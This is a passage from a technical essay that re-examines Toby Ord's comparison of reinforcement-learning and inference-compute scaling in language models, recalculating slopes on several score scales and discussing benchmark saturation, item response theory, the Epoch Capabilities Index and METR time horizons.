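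Scores can also stay flat or fall as compute rises. On a flat stretch, a difference of one question can change the amount of compute that matches a given score by an order of magnitude or more. If a score falls and then recovers, several amounts of compute give the same score, so the comparison has no single answer.

### Does RL raise the plateau of the inference curve?

Different models' inference curves may also level off at different scores. If an older model levels off at 70%, no amount of inference compute will bring it up to a newer model's 75%.

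A reader of Ord's online essay objected that he had measured the part of the S-curve before the plateau, where extra inference does raise scores more than extra RL. But more training also raises the plateau, the reader argued, and developers do RL to reach scores that the earlier model could never reach. The reader proposed a test using xAI's Grok 4, which they guessed had used 10,000x or more RL compute. Ord's rule implies that a version from before that RL should match the finished model if it gets 100x more inference (for example, ten parallel attempts, each ten times as long), but the reader doubted that it would.

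Ord agreed that RL lets models make good use of longer reasoning, and considered this its main benefit. As evidence, he compared two Anthropic models on an AIME-style test. Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was not a reasoning model, scored only slightly below the trend line of Claude Sonnet 3.7, its likely successor after RL. The much larger gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, which RL had made useful. He therefore replied that most of the gain from RL depends on longer answers, which developers pay for at every use.

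This reply doesn't answer the objection, which included no prediction about Grok 4. The reply also concedes that the older model could not have used the extra tokens well. If so, giving that model 100x more inference would not produce the same gain as the RL. The two positions are compatible if the 10,000x rule applies only to scores that the less trained model can reach by thinking for longer.

Epoch AI roughly shares this view. It agrees with Ord that inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks that a model can solve with more inference. It adds that RL has also enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference had solved before, including many of the long tasks that the research organisation METR uses to test models.

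Other evidence suggests that plateaus differ in height. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined, and that models with more training compute reached higher scores. This doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because training compute includes pre-training. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar pattern, in which more capable models are somewhat more efficient and keep gaining from extra inference for longer before the returns level off.

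Two hypothetical models illustrate how this affects an equal-score comparison. The older model's score plateaus at 70%, and the newer one, trained with ten times the RL compute, plateaus at 90%. Both reach half of their plateau with the same number of tokens. If s is a model's score divided by its plateau, each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the odds s/(1 − s) by 4 for both models.

| Score to match | Extra tokens the older model needs | OOMs of RL per OOM of inference |
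|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0x | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3.2x | 2.0 |
| 60% | 6.2x | 1.3 |
| 65% | 14x | 0.9 |
| 69% | 157x | 0.5 |
| 70% or more | no amount is enough | none |

At a score of 50%, this chart agrees almost exactly with Ord's rule. At 65%, RL is the more effective of the two, and from 70% upwards only RL works. A researcher who measured the gap only near the middle of the score range would find the threefold shift but miss RL's advantage at higher scores.

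A gap between the curves that widens as scores rise is a sign that the models themselves differ in what they can do. A wrong answer key or another ceiling in the test doesn't cause this effect, because it limits both models and cancels out. If the curves are parallel, one exchange rate between the two kinds of compute applies at every score, but if the gap widens, a researcher should report it at several scores, along with the highest score the older model reached and whether it was still improving there.

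The Sonnet comparison can't show which of these patterns applies because Sonnet 3.6 has only one point on the chart. Finding out would require scores for the older model with 10 or 30 times as many tokens, either from longer reasoning or from a vote over many attempts.

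## The RL-versus-inference comparison recalculated on each scale

Ord published the endpoints of the lines he compared, so anyone can recalculate the ratio of the two slopes on another scale. He read the endpoints off OpenAI's charts and rounded them. The factor of two and the 10,000x are his own results. The other ratios and multipliers below are calculated from his rounded readings and are only as accurate as those readings.

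### The o1 panels

Each o1 panel spans two OOMs of compute. With 100x more inference the score goes from 20% to 80%, and with 100x more RL it goes from 33% to 66%. On a scale h, the inference slope divided by the RL slope is

r = (h(0.80) − h(0.20)) / (h(0.66) − h(0.33)),

because the two OOMs in each slope cancel. In log-odds, 80% is 1.386 and 20% is −1.386, a gain of 2.773. A score of 66% is 0.663 and 33% is −0.708, a gain of 1.371. Dividing the gains gives r = 2.02. The same steps on the other scales give:

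| Scale | Gain from 100x inference | Gain from 100x RL | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 60 points | 33 points | 1.82 |
| Probit | 1.68 | 0.85 | 1.97 |
| Log-odds | 2.77 | 1.37 | 2.02 |
| Log error rate (fall, natural log) | 1.39 | 0.68 | 2.04 |

The ratio r is nearly the same in log-odds (2.02) and log error (2.04) because both ranges are centred near 50%. If a score rises from p to 1 − p, its log-odds rise by 2 ln((1 − p)/p) and its log error rate falls by half as much, ln((1 − p)/p). Halving both gains leaves r unchanged, so the two scales give the same ratio for any two ranges centred on 50%. The small gap here arises because the inference range is centred at 50% and the RL range at 49.5%. Percent correct gives a lower ratio because it weights every point equally, while log-odds gives more weight to the stretches from 20% to 33% and from 66% to 80%, which only the inference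 panel covers.

Ord calls the RL slope almost exactly half the inference slope, which is more accurate in log-odds than in the percentage points he measured. If the RL readings are exactly one third and two thirds, RL raises the odds of a correct answer fourfold, from 1:2 to 2:1, while inference raises them sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. The logarithm of 16 is twice the logarithm of 4, so the inference slope is exactly twice the RL slope (r = 2).

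Both panels cover scores from 33% to 66%, so the same numbers can be used to compare RL and inference over an equal score gain. RL takes 2 OOMs to cover that range. Inference takes 1.10 OOMs if its curve is linear in percentage points and 0.99 if it is linear in log-odds. The choice of scale affects only the interpolation, and it changes the inference estimate by about 10%.

### The o3 chart

The graph from the o3 launch gives a less stable ratio. It rises from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute but has no inference curve, so its RL slope can only be compared with the inference slope from the o1 panel.

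| Scale | Inference per OOM (o1 panel) | RL per OOM (o3 chart) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 30 points | 15.5 points | 1.94 |
| Log-odds | 1.39 | 0.76 | 1.82 |
| Log error rate (fall, natural log) | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.52 |

RL looks better in log-odds and log error than in percent correct because its curve reaches 88%, while the inference gain it is measured against runs from 20% to 80%. The extra 8 points equal 13% of that inference gain in percent correct, 22% in log-odds, and 37% in log error.

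RL would still have the shallower slope on any scale a researcher is likely to choose. For the slopes to be equal, the 8 points between 80% and 88% would have to count for more than the 60 points between 20% and 80%. Log error is the most favorable to RL of the three scales, but it gives those 8 points little more than a third of the weight they would need. It is also the least suitable scale for this chart, because the curve starts at 26% and log error gives little weight to gains at low scores.

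Ord notes that the o3 chart uses a different version of the AIME from the o1 panel, which further weakens the yardstick. Suppose that version is easier, so that a model scoring 50% on the o1 panel's exam would score about 57% on it, with the same difference in log-odds at every score. The o3 chart would then run from about 21% to 84% on the o1 panel's exam. In log-odds, r would stay at 1.82 because a constant shift cancels, but in log error it would rise from 1.52 to 1.70. If the o3 version is harder, r in log error would fall instead. The o3 chart's axis also leaves out any extra inference that o3 used, and correcting for that would raise r on every scale.

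### Turning the ratio into RL compute

A 100x increase in inference is two OOMs, and RL needs r times as many, so matching it takes a 10^(2r)x increase in RL compute. Ord's 10,000x is the value for r = 2. Because r is in the exponent, each change of 0.1 multiplies the answer by about 1.6, so a small error in reading a chart can change it substantially. The next table shows the matching RL compute, calculated from unrounded ratios, and how it changes if one endpoint is off by 3 points, slightly less than one question on a 30-question AIME.

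| Readings | Percent correct | Log-odds | Log error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1 panels, as Ord read them** | 4,300x | 11,000x | 12,000x |
| RL ends at 69% instead of 66% | 2,200x | 4,700x | 4,000x |
| RL ends at 63% | 10,000x | 30,000x | 47,000x |
| Inference ends at 83% instead of 80% | 6,600x | 22,000x | 37,000x |
| Inference ends at 77% | 2,800x | 6,100x | 4,700x |
| **o3 chart, as Ord read it** | 7,400x | 4,500x | 1,100x |
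| RL ends at 91% instead of 88% | 4,900x | 2,000x | 430x |
| RL ends at 85% | 12,000x | 9,700x | 3,000x |

With the readings as they stand, five of the six figures are within a factor of 2.4 of Ord's 10,000x. The exception is log error on the o3 chart, which gives about a ninth of Ord's figure.

For the o1 panels, a 3-point error in reading one score matters as much as the choice of scale. It can move the log-odds figure from 11,000x down to 4,700x or up to 30,000x. If both ends of the RL line are off by 3 points in directions that compound, the figure could be anywhere from 2,300x to 100,000x. Epoch AI reads the first point on the o3 chart as around 25%, while Ord reads it as 26%. Using Epoch AI's reading lowers the log-odds figure from 4,500x to 3,900x.

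The o3 chart is most sensitive at its upper end on a log-error scale. Moving the last point between 85% and 91% changes the matching RL compute by a factor of seven on that scale and by a factor of 2.4 in percent correct.

Ord's larger conclusion holds under all six ratios. He estimated that a jump the size of a new GPT generation would take 1,000,000x more RL compute, and the ratios put that figure between about 37,000x and 1,400,000x. He reads a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 as suggesting that its RL compute had already caught up with its pre-training compute. If so, even a 37,000x increase in RL compute would multiply total training compute by about 19,000. Grok 4 used 200,000 GPUs, so a run of the same length would need about 3.7 billion.

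Another of Ord's estimates barely changes. Under the online essay, he calculated RL's direct contribution to future gains, with answer length held fixed. He assumed that developers would add two OOMs of inference for every OOM of RL. Each inference OOM also has twice the effect of an RL OOM, so RL contributes one fifth of the gains. If an inference OOM has r times the effect of an RL OOM, RL's share is 1/(1 + 2r), which is between 20% and 25% for all six ratios.

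### Splitting Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain

The scale matters much more in the calculation Ord published earlier the same month. He wanted to know how much of the improvement in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came from RL and how much from longer answers. He compared it with its likely base model, the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6.

He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of its answer length, drew a trend line, and extended it back to the length of Sonnet 3.6's answers. The gap between the line and Sonnet 3.6's actual score is the RL boost, the improvement that needed no extra tokens. He attributed the rest of the gain to inference.

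On MATH Level 5, RL added 6 points and inference added 28, so inference accounted for 82% of the gain. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, RL added 9 points and inference 15, making inference's share 63%. On a mock AIME, RL added 4 points and inference 45, making inference's share 92%.

The tests differ greatly in size. MATH Level 5 contains the 1,324 hardest questions from the test portion of a large collection of competition problems (Epoch AI, *MATH Level 5*). The mock AIME has only 45 questions, which students in OTIS, an olympiad training programme, wrote to imitate the real exam (Epoch AI, *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*).

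Ord worked from scores and average answer lengths that Epoch AI publishes. These are the entries needed to repeat the split, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

| Test | Sonnet 3.6 | Sonnet 3.7, thinking off | Sonnet 3.7, 64K thinking budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 57% (451) | 68% (823) | 91% (13,667) |
| GPQA Diamond | 55% (354) | 66% (591) | 77% (13,013) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% (593) | 22% (1,436) | 58% (26,990) |

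On the mock AIME, Sonnet 3.7 scores 22% with thinking off and 58% with the 64K budget, or −1.27 and 0.32 in log-odds. The longer answers use 1.27 OOMs more tokens, so the slope is 1.25 per OOM. Sonnet 3.6 wrote 0.38 OOMs fewer tokens than Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off, and extending the trend back that far gives −1.74 (15%). Sonnet 3.6 actually scored 8% (−2.44), so the RL boost is 0.70. The total gain from 8% to 58% is 2.77, so RL accounts for 25% of it and inference for 75%.

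| Inference's share of the gain | Ord's figure | Percent correct, trend through two points | Log-odds | Log error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 82% | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | 63% | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 92% | 94% | 75% | 103% |

A trend through two points reproduces Ord's split well except on GPQA Diamond, where his total gain is 24 points, compared with 22 in the table. Epoch AI also lists a score of 80% for one setting of Sonnet 3.7, so his chart probably included a higher point.

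Measuring gains in log-odds instead of percentage points shifts the split between RL and inference in opposite directions on the two mathematics tests, because log-odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On MATH Level 5, Sonnet 3.7 ends at 91%, so the gain from longer answers counts for more. On the mock AIME, Sonnet 3.6 starts at 8%, so the RL boost counts for more, and RL's share rises from 6% in points to 25% in log-odds.

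The 25% is also somewhat uncertain. A score of 8% on 45 questions is between three and four correct answers, and one more or one fewer would move RL's share, in log-odds, to 17% or 34%. On the log error scale, RL's share comes out above 100%, which is impossible. This happens because the trend line on that scale predicts only 6% for answers as short as Sonnet 3.6's, but Sonnet 3.6 scored higher. Log error changes little at such low scores, as in the early part of the o3 chart.

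After trying S-shaped trend lines, Ord wrote that "no matter what kind of sigmoid we fit", the RL boost stays substantially smaller than the inference boost, and smaller in proportional terms too. In the log-odds column, the RL boost is also smaller on all three tests, and the proportional gains show the same pattern. For example, on the logistic trend, RL raises the mock AIME score from 8% to 15%, not quite doubling it, and longer answers then nearly quadruple it.

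Ord's claim can be supported without fitting a curve, as long as Sonnet 3.7's score rises with answer length. At Sonnet 3.6's shorter length, Sonnet 3.7 must then score below its own result with thinking off, so the RL boost can't be larger than the gap between Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off. In log-odds, that gap is 23% of the total gain on MATH Level 5, 46% on GPQA Diamond and 43% on the mock AIME. In points, it is 32%, 50% and 28%. The RL boost can therefore at most equal the boost from inference, and only on GPQA Diamond measured in points. "Substantially smaller" is fair for the mathematics tests but generous for GPQA Diamond, where Ord's own split is 9 points for RL and 15 for inference.

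That limit also explains why an earlier analysis of the same models reached such a different result. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) concluded that RL and longer thinking contributed about equally. In it, Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-curve of score against pre-training compute and used it to convert each improvement into the extra pre-training compute that would have produced the same score. For Sonnet 3.7, the combined improvement was equivalent to roughly 10x the pre-training compute, with a plausible range from 1x to 100x.

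Ho and Berg credited RL with the entire step from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 writes 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, and Ord counted the benefit of those tokens as inference. Converting scores through an S-curve gives results close to log-odds, so the comparable figures are the 23%, 46% and 43% above. "About equal" fits two of the three tests. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to credit RL or inference for the longer answers that RL taught the model to write, which a better scale can't resolve.

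The scores are another source of doubt. Epoch AI measured Sonnet 3.6 at 55% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points, while Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings. On the percentage-point scale, the trend line for Sonnet 3.7 gives 64% at Sonnet 3.6's answer length, so using Anthropic's figure would leave no RL boost. Ord avoided this problem by taking every score from one evaluator.

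His assumption about the base model is safer, because an error there would strengthen his conclusion. If Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 on a better base than Sonnet 3.6, some of the apparent RL boost came from the base, and RL's true share is even smaller.

In Epoch AI's data, Sonnet 3.7 has an inference slope of 19 points per OOM on MATH Level 5 and 28 on the mock AIME. In log-odds, the two slopes are almost the same, at 1.28 and 1.25, and the slope in the o1 panel is 1.39. If a model's log-odds slope is the same on easier and harder tests, slopes from different score ranges can be compared on that scale. The match is only weak evidence of this, because the mock AIME is small and its slope has a standard error of up to 0.4. GPQA Diamond, with a slope of 0.41, doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because longer reasoning helps less when a question depends on knowing a fact.

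None of this gives an RL slope for Sonnet 3.7, since Anthropic hasn't said how much RL compute it used.

### Epoch AI's reply

In a February 2026 response to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks within a model's reach. It also suggests in a footnote that the returns to inference might be better than Ord says, because he mostly considered longer reasoning and left out other methods, such as sampling many answers and choosing the best.

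OpenAI's figures for o1 don't support the footnote, at least for majority voting on the AIME. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, a slope of 0.30 in log-odds per OOM, compared with 1.39 for longer reasoning and 0.69 for RL. The ceiling explains little of this gap, because log-odds already allows for it. Voting also has a shallower slope than RL in percentage points and in log error. Picking the best of 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function gives 0.51 in log-odds per OOM, which is still below RL, but its slope in log error is steeper than RL's. Ord's claim that inference has the steeper slope therefore applies to longer reasoning, and a developer who could only add more attempts might well prefer RL.

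Changing the scale can test one objection to Ord's comparison, that RL looked weak because its scores were approaching 100%. The o1 panels don't support this objection, since allowing for the limit makes RL look slightly worse. The o3 chart partly supports it, because r falls from 1.94 to 1.82 in log-odds and to 1.52 in log error. Epoch AI's reply raises other objections instead, which are harder to answer.

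Epoch AI points out that Ord reads his slopes off a small number of points. Changing the scale doesn't help because the points stay the same, and the 3-point errors above show how much those few points matter. Log-odds raises r on the o1 panels but lowers it on the o3 chart. More scores per curve, on a longer test, would narrow the range.

OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, which is a problem whichever vertical scale is used. The labelled version of the chart in Ord's preprint largely resolves it. An error in the horizontal scale would directly change r. If the RL panel had covered 2.2 OOMs instead of 2, the log-odds ratio would have been 2.22, and the matching RL compute 28,000x instead of 11,000x.

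**The slope depends on the training recipe.** In Epoch AI's example, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's. If developers had doubled the slope of o1's recipe while the inference slope stayed the same, r would be 1.01 instead of 2.02, and about 100x more RL would match 100x more inference. None of the scales changes the result nearly as much.

Epoch AI has a plausible reason to expect an improvement. RL was such a small part of the cost of training o1 and o3 that OpenAI had little need to make it efficient. But Epoch AI has no measurement of RL at that scale.

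Ord doubts that the other leading companies get notably better returns from RL than OpenAI, since their base models and reasoning models are roughly as good as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence, because companies with similar scores may have used very different amounts of RL compute. The argument also dates from late 2025, so it doesn't cover later recipes.

RL lets a model do tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference. Comparing the RL and inference slopes leaves out these tasks on any scale, because it only covers cases where both methods can reach the same score.

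Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, software and chips improve, and models reason more concisely. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it could cost $500 two years later. Across the whole range, a hundredfold increase in inference would become affordable in two to three years.

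This objection concerns what follows from Ord's slopes, not the slopes themselves. In the discussion under his essay, Ord had assumed a slower fall of about half an OOM (roughly 3x) a year, at which a hundredfold saving takes four years. Epoch AI has reservations too, including that the fall may look faster than it is because small models trained on larger models' answers do unusually well on benchmarks.

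### Answers that grow during training

A reader of the online essay also objected to Ord's explanation of RL's shallow slope. Ord had connected the slope to how little information RL extracts from its compute, less than a ten-thousandth as much per FLOP as pre-training. The reader replied that a constant disadvantage shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its steepness. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on.

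Longer answers would make RL's slope shallower. A model in RL gets one signal per answer, right or wrong, so each signal takes more compute as answers grow. Ord agreed that this could be part of the explanation and pointed to the DeepSeek-R1 paper. It reports that the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by RL alone, grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows as the square of that number, which alone would halve the slope. The reader generalised this: if length grows as the k-th power of the number of steps, RL needs k + 1 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as it would with answers of constant length.

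The halving is an upper estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because its answers were already 500 tokens long when training began. Total tokens grew about 880x between step 80 and step 8,000, compared with 10,000x under the square rule, so RL needed about 1.5 times as many OOMs of compute as of steps. The ratio was higher late in training, at about 1.7 for the last tenfold increase in steps.

If longer answers account for much of the factor of two in the o1 panels, developers could recover some of the slope by keeping answers short during training. The reader thought developers had little reason to do so while good training problems were scarcer than compute, and expected RL's disadvantage to shrink as spending on problems caught up. In Ord's comparison, RL needs a 1,000,000x increase in compute, or 100 cubed, to match a 100x increase in pre-training. The reader guessed the true power was between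 1.5 and 2, which would put the RL equivalent of a GPT-sized jump between 1,000x and 10,000x. That is lower than any estimate obtained by changing the scale on Ord's charts.

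## What to measure when a test is saturated

The recalculation above was possible because o1 scored between 20% and 80%. It doesn't work for models that score in the high 90s on the AIME. Suppose one model would solve 99% of AIME questions in the long run and another would solve 99.9%. They are 2.3 units apart in log-odds, and at the inference slope from the o1 panel, closing that gap would take about 45 times the compute. But on a 30-question exam, the weaker model would score 100% on 74% of attempts and the stronger one on 97%. No transform can separate two equal scores, so a researcher needs new questions or a different way of measuring.

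### Linking a harder test to the old one

The simplest replacement for a saturated test is a harder one, but this is usually temporary. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A harder test gives strong models room to improve, but weaker models and low-compute settings may score close to 0%, where slopes are just as hard to measure.

If a researcher measures both RL and inference on the new test, the old one no longer matters. The trouble starts when they want to extend an old curve with new data. Suppose a model scores 50% on the old test with one unit of inference compute and 80% with 10 units. The researcher then switches to a harder test, where the same model scores 20% with 100 units and 50% with 1,000. Each test shows a slope of 30 points per OOM, or 1.39 in log-odds. Neither shows what happened between 10 and 100 units, because no setting has a score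 on both tests. Running the 10-unit setting on the new test would fill the gap:

| Score with 10 units on the new test | How much harder the new test is, in log-odds | Gain from 10 to 100 units, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 0 |
| 5.9% | 4.16 | 1.39 |
| 1.5% | 5.55 | 2.77 |

Between 10 and 100 units, the model stopped improving in the top row, kept improving at its earlier rate in the middle row, and improved at twice that rate in the bottom row. The original four scores fit all three cases equally well.

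The linking score should be far from the top and bottom of both tests, but here it is near the bottom of the new one. With 30 questions on each test, the 4.16 in the middle row has a standard error of about 0.9, which corresponds to a factor of 4.5 in inference compute. Running more models or settings on both tests reduces this error, provided the new test is harder by the same amount for all of them.

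Epoch AI's data include a real example of such a link. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, scored 78% on the OTIS mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is 2.7 log-odds units harder for this model. The smaller GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath at high effort, and would score about 57% on the mock AIME if the same gap applied. The gap may be different for GPT-5 nano, because the two tests differ in content as well as difficulty, and a model can be relatively better at school competition problems than at expert-level mathematics.

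Test designers can avoid some of this linking by putting easy and hard questions in one test, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that the mixture makes results noisier. If a test has 1,000 questions of equal difficulty, the standard error in log-odds is about 0.06 for a model that solves half of them. If the difficulties are spread evenly over a range of 10 log-odds units, the standard error is about 0.10 for any model well inside the range. The equal-difficulty test is more precise for models that score between about 11% and 89% on it, and the mixed test is more precise for other models.

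### Ability scores from item response theory

Psychologists who design exams for people have a standard method for putting different tests on one scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes item response theory (IRT) as a way to distinguish a test-taker's true ability from the difficulty of the test. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

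P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

so the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b. A model with an ability one unit higher has 2.7 times the odds on every question. In the middle row of the linking example, the new questions are 4.16 units more difficult than the old ones, which is why a model with a θ of 1.39 (when b is 0 on the old test) gets 80% on one test and 5.9% on the other.

A statistician estimates the θ and b values together from a table showing which questions each person answered correctly. EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, uses this method, called Rasch analysis, for its English test for aviation staff. According to EUROCONTROL, the analysis shows whether candidates and questions fit on the same measurement scale.

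Measuring slopes with IRT doesn't require every model to take every question, as long as enough models or questions overlap to connect the data. IRT also works question by question, which removes the flattening that comes from averaging over easy and hard questions.

IRT needs results for each question, so a published average is not enough. It also assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. RL could break this assumption by making a model much better at algebra and only a little better at geometry. IRT alone can't fix a saturated test, because a perfect score gives an infinite θ, just as it gives infinite log-odds.

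### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known ability score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. It works with overall scores, so each benchmark plays the part that a single question plays in IRT. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve of the form

s = 1/(1 + e^(−a(E − d))),

where s is a model's score, E is its ECI value, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. The Rasch model has no a, because it treats every question as equally steep. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve will probably saturate quickly, while one with a shallow curve separates models over a wider range. Models that have taken several benchmarks provide the links between them.

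*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort gets 150. Different anchors would multiply the RL and inference slopes by the same factor, so this choice doesn't affect a comparison between them. The logistic shape does matter, because it determines which gains count as equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as a rise from 85 to 100. A slope in ECI points therefore depends on the same kind of assumption as a slope in log-odds, though the assumption is less visible.

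For RL, the most troublesome assumption is that ability is a single number. Ord has argued that RL improves only the capabilities that have checkable answers and that AI companies care enough about to train heavily, so benchmarks have become less representative of everything else. He thinks the same is true of inference, but to a lesser degree. Suppose RL lifts a model by 10 ECI points on mathematics and coding benchmarks and by nothing on the others. Its overall gain will be between 0 and 10 points, depending on how many of the 41 benchmarks are about mathematics and coding. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for those two fields, which partly solves the problem.

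An index can also have too few results linking its benchmarks. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use, with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public and internal data, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with the public ones, even though both use the same formula. Epoch AI gives priority to testing the leading models, so the public index has fewer results for smaller models, whose RL compute academic researchers are most likely to know.

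### Task length as a scale

METR's time horizon measures task difficulty by how long humans take, independently of AI scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, it was around 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. When no reliable human time exists, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve of success against task length. With t as the length, H as the horizon and k as the steepness, the curve is

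ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(ln H − ln t).

When t equals H, the success rate p is 50%, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which p is 80%, and it would be a quarter of H if k were 1. This model is close to the Rasch model, with ln H as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, but people's working times fix the difficulties in advance. METR can therefore add a new task to the scale as soon as it has timed it, without needing any model to take both old and new tasks.

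Human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if human time predicted difficulty well, it would have had close to even odds on all of these tasks. A little more compute would mainly affect the mixed third.

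The gap is wider between fields. METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but a suite can measure them only as far as its longest tasks allow. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only 5 of the 228 take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Finding that a model's success rate falls to 50% at 20 hours requires tasks both shorter and longer than 20 hours. With five tasks, the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 22 percentage points if all six attempts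 at a task tend to have the same result, and 9 points if the attempts are independent. The fitted horizon then depends mostly on the shape of the logistic curve at shorter task lengths, just as a fitted plateau depends mostly on the earlier part of the curve when a run stops too early.

Errors in the task lengths also matter more near the top of a test's range. METR (2026) expects them to raise the most capable models' 50% horizons and lower their 80% horizons. One approach suggests that correcting for these errors would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Capping task lengths at 8 hours would cut those 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

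Contamination can affect this measure as well. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. Because the topic of each task is public, a developer could train on similar material, perhaps without meaning to, and lengthen its model's horizon.

### Tokens for a model and time for a person

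Task length, unlike percent correct, lets us compare what extra compute does for a model with what extra time does for a person. Ord asked in a 2026 post whether an AI benefits as much from 10x the tokens as a human does from 10x the time. On METR's scale, this can be expressed as an exponent e, the orders of magnitude of task length gained per order of magnitude of tokens. For people, e is about 1 by construction, since a task ten times as long takes a person ten times the time. A model with an e of 0.5 needs 100 times the tokens to handle tasks ten times as long.

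In a separate essay, Ord examined a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that plots time horizon against token cost. The human line is fairly straight, because an engineer costs about eight times as much for an 8-hour task as for a 1-hour task. The AI agents all show diminishing returns, and their horizons eventually stall. This flattening can't come from a maximum score of 100%, since a horizon has no maximum. It could come from the length of the longest tasks in the suite or from a limit on the agent's tokens or time. But the agents on this chart stalled at different horizons, so a shared limit is unlikely to explain all of it.

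Redwood Research instead argues that the straight early part of such curves is not really inference scaling, because bigger jobs simply take more work. In that part, a model uses tokens roughly in proportion to the size of the task, as a person uses hours, and its cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. In some cases, the tokens are hard to avoid. A software project, for example, needs at least the tokens that make up its code, whereas a model could in principle give the numerical answer to a mathematics problem in one token.

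An exchange rate between RL and inference worked out on the AIME may not hold on METR's tasks, or vice versa, because the two inference slopes don't measure quite the same thing. On the AIME, the questions stay the same while the model thinks for longer, so the whole slope is a gain from extra thinking. METR's tasks vary widely in length, so part of the slope arises only because a small token budget cuts the model off before it can finish a long task.

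### Inference slopes on seven harder tests

The most thorough recent measurements of inference slopes come from the UK AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven tests.

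Each model could use 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on the cybersecurity ones. When the text in an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. On the main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The researchers ran five attempts at each task in each version and plotted the share that succeeded within a given number of tokens.

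They then measured how much each score rose from the largest budget that other evaluators typically use to their own. Dividing by the number of OOMs between the two budgets gives a slope:

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, points | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
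| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

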